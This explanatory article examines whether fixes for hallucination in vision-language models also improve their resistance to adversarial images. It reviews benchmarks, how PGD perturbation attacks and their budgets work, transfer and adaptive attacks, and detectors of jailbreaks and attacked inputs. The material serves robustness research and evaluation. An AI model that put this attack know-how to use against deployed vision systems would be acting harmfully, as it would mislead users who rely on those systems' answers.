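# Does reducing hallucinations in vision-language models improve their resistance to adversarial images?

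## What are hallucinations and adversarial images, and how is each measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text and answers in text. It can caption a photograph, for instance, or answer a question about a chart. A VLM hallucinates when it describes things that are not in an image that nobody has tampered with. It can also fail on an adversarial image, which somebody has slightly and deliberately altered so that the model misreads it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *HYDRA* that earlier research mostly studied the two failures separately. Both lead the model to say something false about an image, so a method that ties its answers more closely to the image might plausibly help with both. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers measure each failure.

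### How a vision-language model works

Most VLMs have three parts. The vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and generates an answer. For an image x and a question q, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the steps roughly like this:

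V = E(x), Z = P(V), answer ~ f( · | [Z; emb(q)] )

Here E is the encoder, P is the projector, f is the language model, and emb(q) is the question as a sequence of word vectors. The square brackets mean that the two sequences are joined end to end, so the language model processes image patches the same way it processes words.

The design is still in use. LLaVA, an open model that later research has used heavily, took its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Its projector was a single matrix, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules, with a newer encoder and a two-layer projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one vector. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions an exception, Fuyu-8B, which has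 no separately trained encoder and feeds the patches to the rest of the model after one simple conversion.

The parts of a VLM can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues joined an encoder of about 417 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model, and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a hard test whose questions come with images, the combined model scored 56.8%. Without the images it still scored 42.3%, where random guessing would give about 12%. A VLM can evidently answer many questions from general knowledge and the wording of the question, but this doesn't help when the image contradicts the answer they suggest.

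### What counts as hallucination, and what causes it

Bai and colleagues define hallucination as text that does not match the visual content, and they sort it into three kinds. Object hallucination means describing an object that is not in the image, as when a caption mentions benches and a fence in a scene that has neither. Attribute hallucination means getting the colour, number or action of a real object in the image wrong. Relation hallucination means describing the objects and their attributes correctly but misstating the relations between them, as when a caption says people are gathered around a woman and watching her when they are doing something else. Omitting an object is also a mismatch, but researchers have mostly set it aside, partly because people who judge captions mind errors more than omissions.

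Hallucinations are usually blamed on the language prior, meaning what the language model predicts from text alone. In an example from the same survey, a model may call a red banana yellow because it has learned that bananas are yellow. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, show LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. The model produces "seven" with or without the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar test with 273 images of animals that have an extra leg.

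Ren and colleagues also tried to identify which part of the model causes the errors. They took questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its CLIP encoder alone, by measuring how closely the image matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". The encoder correctly identified whether the object was present 83% of the time, and they conclude that the language side is mainly responsible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the accuracy, precision (84%) and recall (98%) they report imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions, so always answering yes would have scored about the same. They also imply that most of these errors were objects LLaVA-1.5 missed, and few were objects it made up.

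Their second piece of evidence is stronger. They compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated. So when the model hallucinates, its answer is close to what it would have given without the image. This fits the language-prior account, but it would also happen if the encoder passed on an unclear signal and the language model had to rely mostly on its language prior.

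Some of those expectations come from objects that tend to appear together in the training data. A kitchen with a refrigerator usually has a microwave, so a model may report a microwave because the image shows a refrigerator. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this with photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 types of object. In images that contained a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables made up 56% to 66% of the objects that four models hallucinated. That is a large share for ten of 80 types, though some of it may only reflect how common those objects are in images generally.

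Other work traces hallucinations to an earlier stage, where the image encoder produces weak visual features. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of plainly different images that CLIP encodes almost alike. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. A language model that receives nearly the same numbers for two different images has little chance of telling them apart. The choice of encoder also affects hallucination. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a VLM whose encoder had been trained on text recognition hallucinated markedly less on text-related tasks than on others.

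All of these causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the question. *ReactBench* (2026) lists co-occurrence bias, a dominant language model, the training objective, and the fading of attention to the image during long answers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini and Tang (2026) attribute hallucinations to the connection between the vision and language parts of the model, where training pushes the image vectors so close to the text vectors that a bias from language obscures fine visual detail.

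### Four benchmarks for hallucination

POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced, tests for hallucinated objects with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The original version has 500 images with six questions each. Half of the questions concern objects that are in the image, and the other half concern absent objects chosen in one of three ways. The random split uses any absent object, and the popular split uses absent objects that are frequent across the whole collection. The last split uses absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, such as a microwave when the picture shows a refrigerator. This split is the hardest, and InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the 2023 tests, scored 74% on it, down from 89% on the random split.

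Li and colleagues named that last split "adversarial", which can seriously mislead readers. Its images are ordinary, unaltered photographs, and only the choice of question makes them difficult, so a high score is no evidence that a model can withstand an adversarial image. *HYDRA* explicitly warns against this misreading, and *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) renames the split to distinguish it from the paper's own attacks. "POPE co-occurrence split" is a clearer name.

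POPE scores are also affected by yes-bias, the tendency to answer yes whatever the image shows. In the 2023 tests, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the co-occurrence split and scored exactly 50%. A smaller shift toward yes can look like an improvement. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examined visual contrastive decoding, a method for reducing hallucinations that compares the model's output on the original image with its output on a distorted copy. On the random split built from MSCOCO, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes too rarely, 39% of the time. The method raised that to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the co-occurrence split built from GQA, another image collection, the model already answered yes to 54% of the questions. The method raised that to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Gains on POPE are therefore more informative when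 the yes rate is also reported.

CHAIR applies to captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

CHAIRi = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is missing from the photograph, so CHAIRi is 0.33. CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption being scored contains an error. Lower scores are better. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they replaced a request for a short caption with a request for a brief description. A model can also improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

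*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) corrects for that. It contains 1,004 images with detailed labels of their visible objects. One half of the benchmark uses the prompt "Describe this image." and reports CHAIR next to Cover, the share of the labelled objects that the description mentions. It also reports Hal, the share of descriptions with any invented object, and Cog, which counts invented objects that a person might also imagine from the scene. The other half consists of yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations, such as whether two named objects are in direct contact. These measures can rank models differently. Among the nine models in the original test, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR, at 4.6% against 5.5% for Qwen-VL, but 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL. This is probably because GPT-4V covered more of each picture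 (67% of the labelled objects against 49%) and so had more chances to invent one. POPE, CHAIR and AMBER are all still in use; Saini and Tang report results on each of them.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond listing objects. It has 1,129 questions about 346 images, such as "Is the right orange circle the same size as the left orange circle?" Human editors altered 181 of the images by masking parts, flipping them or changing objects and colours, so that the correct answer to a question can change with the image. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the image. A model that relies on memory will tend to give the same answer each time and fail. GPT-4V scored 31% in 2023, and the other models all scored below 16%.

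### What makes an image adversarial

The edits in HallusionBench change what the picture shows, whereas an adversarial image still shows the same scene to a person. The correct answer therefore stays the same, and only the model's response changes.

More formally, take an image x, a question q, the correct answer y and a model f. Let L be a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. The worst case is the small change δ that solves

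maximise L( f(x + δ, q), y ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where x + δ must still be a valid image. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Some attacks are targeted: the attacker fixes a particular false answer in advance, perhaps an object that is not there, and looks for the change that makes this answer most likely. The output may then look just like an object hallucination, which is why researchers can run POPE or AMBER on attacked images and score the answers in the usual way.

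A common budget is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and this budget lets each number move up or down by at most 8. A pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200 could range from 112 to 128 in red, 56 to 72 in green, and 192 to 208 in blue. People rarely notice changes of that size.

Random noise can do far less harm than an adversarial change with the same per-pixel limit. An image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 color values. Suppose, as a simplification, that each value has the same small influence on the model's output and that these influences add up. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so their typical total effect grows with the square root of the number of values. If all the shifts push the output the same way, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of values. For this image, the coordinated change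 would have about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size per pixel. Real networks are more complicated, but this reasoning explains why tolerance of noise is poor evidence of resistance to attack. When Lee and colleagues added moderate random noise to the MMMU-Pro images, GLM-5.3's score showed no clear overall drop, while severe noise lowered it by 21 points. These results don't show how the model would handle a much smaller change chosen to do harm.

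Nobody can check every permitted change to an image, so an attack may miss the most damaging one. A model's accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes any model look robust. Much also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its internal parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image on one model and uses it against another. This works often enough to matter, particularly, as *HYDRA* notes, between models with similar encoders. An adaptive attack is stronger still, because it is designed with knowledge of the defence in use.

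An attack labelled white-box may not be white-box for the model being tested. *ORCA*, for example, uses the label for one of its two attacks because the attack was built with full access to ImageBind. The VLMs under test were different models, so for them this was a transfer attack, and surviving it is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a white-box attack on the VLM itself. (The paper gives the attack's budget as 16/225, apparently a typo for 16/255.)

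### Accuracy under attack and the drop

Three quantities describe how a model copes with attacks. Accuracy on clean images is the share of correct answers on the original, unaltered pictures. Accuracy under attack is the same share on the attacked versions. The drop under attack is the first minus the second, in percentage points. An invented example shows how easily they part company:

| | Clean images | Attacked images | Drop under attack |
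|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Same model with a hallucination fix | 90% | 61% | 29 points |

Out of 1,000 questions, the fix lets the model answer 50 more correctly on clean images and 10 more on attacked ones. But the attack now reduces the number of correct answers by 290, up from 250. The fixed model is therefore a slightly better choice where attacks are expected, even though the fix did not make it less sensitive to them.

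The drop in accuracy and the accuracy under attack can each mislead when reported alone. A model that answers yes to every POPE question scores 50% on both clean and attacked images, so its drop is zero even though it is useless. Accuracy under attack can rise just because a fix raises accuracy on clean images. If the fixed model had scored 65% on attacked images, its accuracy there would have risen by five points, but the attack would have lowered its accuracy by as much as before. Random guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions, so 60% under attack is not far above guessing.

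Reducing hallucination could affect resistance to adversarial images in three ways. The two properties may improve together, in which case a fix for hallucination should raise accuracy on attacked images and shrink the drop from clean to attacked accuracy. They may be unrelated, in which case the fix helps on clean images but the attack still lowers accuracy by about as much as before. Or they may trade off, in which case the attack lowers accuracy by more after the fix and, in the plainest case, the model becomes less accurate on attacked images than it was before the fix. The invented model seems to support either the first answer or the last, depending on which column one reads. The same three possibilities apply in reverse to adversarial training, where a model that learns from attacked images may then hallucinate less, just as much, or more.

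## Why might the two failures share a cause?

Whether a hallucination fix should also help against attacks depends on what causes hallucinations. An adversarial image works by shifting the numbers that the vision encoder passes to the language model. If ordinary hallucinations also arise because those numbers shift too easily, a more stable encoder should help with both. But if a model reports a microwave that isn't there because kitchens usually have one, the encoder may be working well, and correcting the language model's reliance on such associations leaves the encoder as vulnerable to attack as before. Evidence exists for both accounts, and one group of researchers has proposed a theory in which the two failures are opposites.

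### Unstable visual features

The case for a common cause starts with the encoder. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) added mild noise to images and measured how much each visual feature varied across 50 noisy copies. The noise did not change what the pictures showed, so a good encoder should have produced nearly the same features each time. Most features stayed steady, but about 15% varied a lot.

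The team then averaged the features over several noisy copies before passing them to the language model. With every type of noise they used, hallucination fell, and it fell further as they averaged more copies. Noise without averaging tended to increase hallucination, so the benefit must have come from the averaging. This is roughly what one would expect if each feature combines a stable part, which reflects the image's content, with an error that depends on fine pixel detail. Averaging would then cancel some of the error and keep the stable part. Randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial images, relies on a similar idea. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

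*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) suggests why an unclear image makes a model invent plausible objects instead of making random mistakes. As Gaussian noise obscures an image, VLMs increasingly overlook the visual evidence and answer from language priors and the object statistics of their training data. On this view, poor vision and strong expectations are two stages of the same error. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, place the weakness slightly later, in the projector, and attribute object hallucination to overconfidence in irrelevant visual features at that step.

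Averaging has two costs. The encoder has to process every image many times, and the result loses detail: a simple classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on the averaged features was right only about 62% of the time. They therefore designed Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), which computes a correction once and reuses it for every new image. The visual half works like this:

1. Take 50 example images and make 50 copies of each, with different random patches masked.
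2. Run the originals and the copies through the encoder. At each layer and patch position, average the internal vectors of the copies and subtract the vector of the original: Δ = mean(h_masked) − h_original.
3. Collect the differences from all the example images and find their first principal direction, d, which is the single direction that captures the most variation among them. This step is meant to discard whatever is peculiar to one image.
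4. For each new image, add a multiple of that direction at every layer and position of the encoder: h ← h + αd.

The textual half applies the same idea to the language model. Liu and colleagues paired accurate captions with versions that a GPT model had rewritten to include hallucinations. They subtracted the false version's internal vectors from the accurate version's, extracted a principal direction from the differences, and added it to each layer of the language model with strength β.

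The visual half is hard to interpret because the paper's main description has "a few patches" of each image masked, but its experimental settings list a mask ratio of 0.99. If that means 99% of each image was masked, the direction may capture how the encoder responds to nearly blank images rather than its stability under mild changes.

VTI did reduce hallucination, however. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 captions, where lower is better:

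| Steering | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 15.2% |
| Vision encoder only | 43.2% | 12.7% |
| Language model only | 41.0% | 12.9% |
| Both | 35.8% | 11.1% |

With both kinds of steering, the captions got about 8% shorter but mentioned slightly more of the objects that were in the images, so the improvement didn't come only from shorter captions. Steering the language model alone helped about as much as steering the encoder alone. Separately, the two methods improved CHAIRs by 7.8 and 10.0 points, and together they improved it by 15.2 points, close to the sum. That suggests they corrected partly different errors, and that unstable vision is only part of the problem.

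The size of the effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5%. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, later tested VTI as a comparison for their own method. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy across the three POPE splits rose from 84.2% to 85.5%, and MiniGPT-4's did not improve.

As for attacks, Liu and colleagues showed that VTI made visual features vary less when they masked, blurred, brightened or warped an image or added noise to it. Those changes were random, and a model can tolerate random changes while remaining very vulnerable to chosen ones. There is also an arithmetical reason for caution. VTI adds the same vector to the features of a clean image x and an attacked image x + δ, so at the layer where it does so, the gap between them stays exactly the same:

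[h(x + δ) + αd] − [h(x) + αd] = h(x + δ) − h(x)

Any steadying effect must come from how later layers process the shifted vectors. The effect may be real, but an attacker with full access to the model could attack the steered model directly by including the fixed vector when computing the attack.

### Small changes that cause or cure hallucinations

Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, used adversarial perturbations to look for a link between the two failures. They estimated the epistemic uncertainty of each visual token, the vector that the encoder produces for a patch of the image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's parameters, and better training could reduce it, unlike uncertainty from noise in the data.

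Monte Carlo dropout is the usual way to estimate a token's uncertainty. It involves running the encoder many times with different random parts switched off and measuring how much each token varies. Seo and colleagues used 1,000 runs, grouped the most uncertain tokens by their variance, and compared the groups. Higher variance went with higher CHAIR scores, and the rank correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

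Running an encoder 1,000 times per image is slow, so Seo and colleagues replaced dropout with an adversarial attack. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases a chosen loss, while keeping the total change within the perturbation budget. The loss was the distance between the encoder's features for the original and altered images, so the attack involved no question and no particular false answer. After 100 steps, the tokens that had moved furthest in the encoder's early layers were largely the ones that dropout had marked as uncertain. Seo and colleagues then masked those tokens in the middle layers to reduce their influence on the rest of the encoding. The models hallucinated less on CHAIR and POPE, even though the language model was unchanged.

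This is probably the most direct evidence for a common cause, because the patches that an attack can move most easily are also the ones associated with hallucination. The theory is a little weaker than the experiment. Seo and colleagues prove that a token's movement under attack sets an upper bound on its uncertainty, assuming the movement is small. This means a token that barely moves cannot be very uncertain. A token that moves a lot could still be fairly certain, so the claim that fragile tokens are uncertain depends on the observed match with dropout.

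The masking method also does not necessarily defend against adversarial images. It would have to find the fragile tokens from pixels that the attacker had already altered, and an adaptive attacker could concentrate on tokens that the mask would not cover.

Small optimised changes to an image can also reduce hallucinations. Visual adversarial perturbation (VAP) adds slight noise to the image, optimised to make the VLM hallucinate less, without changing the model's weights. On eight VLMs from 2023 and 2024, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on POPE. So a model's answer on a clean image is sometimes wrong by such a narrow margin that a slight change to the pixels can correct it.

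If adding noise to an image corrects a hallucination, that does not mean the encoder caused the error. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its visual evidence and its prior expectation add up to more than zero. The expectation contributes +1.0 and the visual evidence, which correctly points to "no", contributes −0.9. The total is +0.1, so the model hallucinates. Noise that shifts the visual evidence by −0.2 corrects the answer, even though the expectation caused the error. VAP, which adds this kind of noise, doesn't make the model more robust either. It leaves the weights unchanged, and an attacker who alters the image afterwards can push the answer back to "yes".

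Xu and colleagues used PGD the other way round, to turn correct answers into hallucinations. Because tiny changes were enough, they conclude that the visual features of many objects lie close to the boundary between a correct answer and a hallucinated one, even in clean images. This inference is doubtful because almost any undefended network fails in the same way. For example, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* that an ordinary image classifier was right on 91.5% of clean images and 0.01% of images attacked with PGD at ε = 8/255. It would be odd to conclude that this classifier was close to error on nearly every clean image, at least in any sense that matters when nobody is attacking.

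A more telling test would be whether the answers that flip under the smallest attacks are also the least reliable under harmless variation. If they were, the case for a common cause would be considerably stronger. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a measure that could be used for this test. It records how much a VLM's answers to the same question vary across several slightly altered copies of an image. The alterations are kept small because a large one would change the input itself, and the answers would no longer show how ambiguous the original was.

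Xu and colleagues also trained on their attacked images, with a method they call Adversarial Contrastive Fine-Tuning. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the POPE co-occurrence split rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent model, from 86.4% to 87.7%. They hoped the training would also produce more robust features, but its loss function gives some reason to doubt this. It pulls the text's vector towards the clean image and pushes it away from the attacked copy, whereas adversarial training normally teaches the model to give the same correct answer on both. The contrastive part thus rewards the encoder for telling the two copies apart, which means responding strongly to a tiny change. The training did reduce hallucination, but that is poor evidence that the model would withstand a new attack.

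### Hallucinations that begin in the language model

The main argument against a common cause is that some hallucinations don't seem to depend on any particular part of the image. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these from mistakes in perceiving the image. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs and tracked its attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch contributes as the model generates a word. In the layers where attention to the image peaks, the model attended to the image about as much when naming invented objects as when naming real ones. The hallucinations therefore didn't occur simply because the model had stopped attending to the image.

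The difference appeared in the content of the patches when they were decoded with the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal vectors into the words they most resemble. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the patches it attended to decoded into fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a mobile phone, it was attending to a blurry area of the ground, whose patches did not decode into anything like a phone.

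They then masked the patches that had received the most attention and had the model describe the image again. Sometimes the invented object disappeared from the description, which Wang and colleagues call visual uncertainty. In one case, the model had mistaken a round, ceramic-looking area for a bowl, and it no longer mentioned a bowl once that area was masked. In other cases, which they call contextual priors, the object stayed in the description and the model's attention moved elsewhere. For example, the model continued to report a microwave in a kitchen that had none. Visual uncertainty accounted for roughly two thirds of the hallucinations they classified.

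That ratio comes from one model, first released in 2023, writing open-ended captions. The two groups also aren't cleanly separated. A model may report a bowl in an ambiguous patch partly because the patch is on a dining table, so both the image and the expectation contribute. Masking the patch would remove the bowl, and the hallucination would count as visual.

The type of question probably matters too. According to Xu and colleagues, language priors influence long answers more, while short answers to questions such as "Is there a truck in the image?" depend more on vision. As evidence, they report that image and text vectors matched less well when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, with an average cosine similarity of −0.122 against 0.158 for correct answers. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that two vectors point in more similar directions.) They also made heat maps of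 the image areas that influenced the answer. When the model missed an object that was present, the map was more spread out than for correct answers. When the model reported an object that was absent, the map was too concentrated, usually on something irrelevant. The differences in entropy, a measure of spread, were small, at 5.1% and 6.2%.

They also changed the quality of the model's vision directly, which gives better evidence about causes. Noise, lower resolution and a weaker encoder each reduced average POPE accuracy, from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. Vision clearly matters for these questions, but the stronger encoder reduced the error rate only from 15.8% to 13.6%, a drop of about one seventh. Some of the remaining errors may also be visual, since the stronger encoder is not perfect, but the test leaves plenty of room for other causes.

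Hallucinations in long captions give some support to the language account. Models hallucinate more later in a caption, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a word's position alone can identify hallucinations. It scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct object. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over six VLMs, position alone scored 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best of seven detectors that use the model's own outputs or internal signals.

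Errors late in a description probably occur because later words depend increasingly on the words the model has already written. But models may also name the obvious objects first and leave the small or blurry ones until the end, in which case the late errors would come partly from difficulty recognizing those objects.

Fixing hallucinations that come from the language model's prior expectations gives no reason to expect robustness to adversarial images. Suppose that extra training teaches the language model not to assume that kitchens contain microwaves. It will make fewer such errors on clean photographs, but the encoder still computes the same features from the same pixels, and an attacker can still find a small change that makes those features resemble a microwave's. Accuracy under attack might rise a little because the model answers more questions correctly to begin with, but there is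 no particular reason for the drop from clean to attacked accuracy to shrink.

Hallucination fixes do not always specify which kind of error they treat. Wang and colleagues mask the confusing patches when the problem is visual, and strengthen the visual evidence during generation when the problem is a contextual prior. A single benchmark score combines both kinds of error, so a fix can improve the score substantially without addressing the encoder's weaknesses.

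### The Neural Uncertainty Principle

Zhang and colleagues instead theorize that adversarial fragility and hallucination lie at opposite extremes of a single trade-off, so reducing one could eventually increase the other. They borrow the mathematics from quantum mechanics, where it limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. The same algebra applies to a model's inputs and the slope of its loss, though the network involves no quantum effects.

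The theory starts with a set of inputs and gives more weight to those with high loss, because they tend to lie near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. It then considers one direction in which an input can change. Each input has a position along that direction, and at that position the loss has a slope, which is how quickly the model's error grows as the input moves. The principle limits two quantities across the weighted inputs:

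ambiguity × sensitivity ≥ ½

Sensitivity (Δp) measures the spread of a quantity derived from those slopes. When it is large, small changes can alter the loss a lot. Ambiguity (Δm*) is the spread in position that remains after allowing for the correlation ρ between position and slope: Δm* = Δx√(1 − ρ²), where Δx is the original spread. It is small when the hard cases form a thin, consistent band along the boundary. Halving ambiguity from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the minimum sensitivity from 5 to 10, so a model with an extremely sharp boundary between answers has to react strongly to small changes near that boundary.

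Zhang and colleagues place adversarial fragility at this sharp extreme and hallucination at the other, where the prompt does too little to constrain the answer. The model then rates many continuations about equally and drifts towards whatever its training has made likely. They warn that suppressing hallucination too aggressively could push language models towards the sharp extreme, where a harmless rewording of a prompt might change the answer completely.

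The inequality itself supports only a weaker claim. It sets a minimum for the product of ambiguity and sensitivity, but it doesn't force a trade-off in models that are well above that minimum. If ambiguity is 4 and sensitivity is 2, the product is 8, and both could fall by half without bringing the product near the minimum. According to the theory, hallucinating models are well above it, so a developer could reduce hallucination for some time before any trade-off became unavoidable.

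The experiments rely on a simpler stand-in, the absolute cosine between an input and the gradient of its loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest):

c = |x · p| ÷ (‖x‖ ‖p‖)

where x is the input and p is the gradient. In image classifiers, c stayed high for misclassified images during training and fell towards zero for correctly classified ones. In a language model, a low c went with a higher risk of hallucination. So a value near zero accompanied success in one setting and failure in the other. That is awkward for the idea of a single scale with reliable behaviour in the middle, since the most reliable images were at the low end.

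The hallucination tests also involved no images. They tested DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a text-only model, on 500 undergraduate mathematics problems. A panel of five other language models counted confident but false or unsupported reasoning as hallucination. The cosine had some predictive value, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.79), but a more ordinary score, based on how far the model's leading predictions were ahead of the alternatives, did almost as well at 0.685. Mistakes in algebra are also very different from describing objects that aren't in an image.

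On the vision side, Zhang and colleagues tested whether weakening the link between images and gradients makes a classifier more robust. During training, they replaced the parts of difficult images that contributed most to the cosine. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.01% to 77.6% in the same ordinary classifier, but it was only 1.3% against an attack that maximised a different loss. An attacker can choose the attack, so the worst-case accuracy was 1.3% at most. After they added a second training term, the lowest accuracy across three attacks was 36.9%, compared with 42.3% for an established form of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues present these as tests of the mechanism rather than a complete defence, but the support for the mechanism is modest.

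The theory also seems to conflict with the findings on unstable features. Liu and colleagues and Seo and colleagues associate hallucination with features that respond too much to small changes, whereas Zhang and colleagues associate it with an input that influences the answer too little. Both could be true of different errors, since the ambiguous bowl fits the first description and the persistent microwave fits the second. Testing this would require computing the cosine for a VLM's images and comparing the two kinds of hallucination.

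### Do hallucinations and attacks leave the same internal signs?

If the two failures had the same cause, they might look alike inside the model. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Conflict means that the model has strong evidence both for and against an answer, and ignorance means that it has little evidence.

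The detector treats each feature entering the model's output layer as evidence for or against each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It combines this evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework that can leave some belief unassigned when evidence is lacking. Conflict is high when there is strong evidence both for and against the same token. The ignorance score is the sum of exp(−e⁻) over all tokens, where e⁻ is the total evidence against a token, so it is high when there is little evidence against the tokens.

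Huang and colleagues tested four VLMs on hallucination questions, adversarial images, jailbreak attempts and out-of-distribution images, which differ in style or quality from the training data. The AUROC scores show how well each kind of uncertainty separated the models' wrong or harmful responses from acceptable ones:

| Type of input | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination questions | 0.761 | 0.657 |
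| Adversarial images | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.757 | 0.665 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 0.894 | 0.948 |

The two failures show overlapping but different signs. Hallucinations showed up mainly as conflict, while errors on adversarial images showed up about equally as conflict and ignorance. In that respect, adversarial images looked more like out-of-distribution images than like hallucinations. Jailbreaks did resemble hallucinations, which is consistent with a separate theory that traces jailbreaks and hallucinations to a shared optimisation problem. When Huang and colleagues compared the score distributions in one model, InternVL2.5, adversarial images were the easiest of the four types to tell apart from the rest.

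InternVL2.5 was an exception to the averages. Ignorance detected its hallucinations better than conflict did, at 0.768 against 0.611, while conflict did better in the other three models. With only four models, and 200 images for each of the two attacks, it's hard to say how general this difference is.

A detector can also predict errors without picking up their cause. Chen and colleagues showed this for detectors of hallucinated objects in captions. They compared deleting the sentences before an object, which moved it nearer the start, with replacing them with neutral text, which kept its position roughly the same. Position accounted for 93% of the fall in the risk score for a detector that adds up the model's attention to the image, and 98% for one that adds up its attention to earlier words in the caption. Both scores therefore mostly reflected how late the object appeared. Huang and colleagues'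 detector was not part of that study, and position matters much less in the short answers they used for hallucinations and adversarial images. But conflict could still predict errors without identifying their cause, because different faults can produce it.

In an image of a kitchen without a microwave, the visual features correctly suggest that there is none, but the language model predicts one anyway. A fix that makes the system rely more on the image would correct this error. Now suppose an attacker alters an image of a kitchen with a refrigerator so that the visual features suggest there is none. The language model still correctly predicts a refrigerator, but the same fix could make the system answer that there isn't one.

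## Do hallucination fixes survive ordinary image damage such as noise and cropping?

Many ordinary photographs are noisy, blurred or badly cropped. A hallucination fix should cope with such damage before anyone relies on it against an attacker, who looks for the change that does the most harm. A proper test measures the model with and without the fix, on both clean images and damaged copies of them. Two of the three main tests leave out one of these four measurements.

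### How damage affects models without a fix

*Hallu-PI* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for hallucination on altered inputs, with 1,260 images of 11 types of object. Four of its seven scenarios apply ordinary damage of random strength (Gaussian noise, defocus blur, fog or pixelation). Two others use common edits, cropping a picture or joining four pictures into a grid. The last leaves the image unchanged but uses a misleading prompt, such as asking which two other fruits appear in a picture of only apples and bananas.

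For the yes/no questions, a model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was "no", which guards against a bias toward answering "yes". Ordinary damage lowered this score only a little. Averaged over nine models, it was 31.9% on clean images, 30.3% with blur, 30.2% with fog, 29.7% with noise and 27.0% with pixelation.

The other three scenarios did more harm. Across 12 models, the average share of descriptions with at least one hallucination rose from 79% to 91% when the picture became part of a grid, and from 77% to 88% after cropping. Misleading prompts raised the share most, from 42% to 68%. GPT-4V, one of the strongest models at the time, resisted the misleading prompts but not the image edits. Its rate rose from 63% to 98% with grids and from 33% to 73% with cropping.

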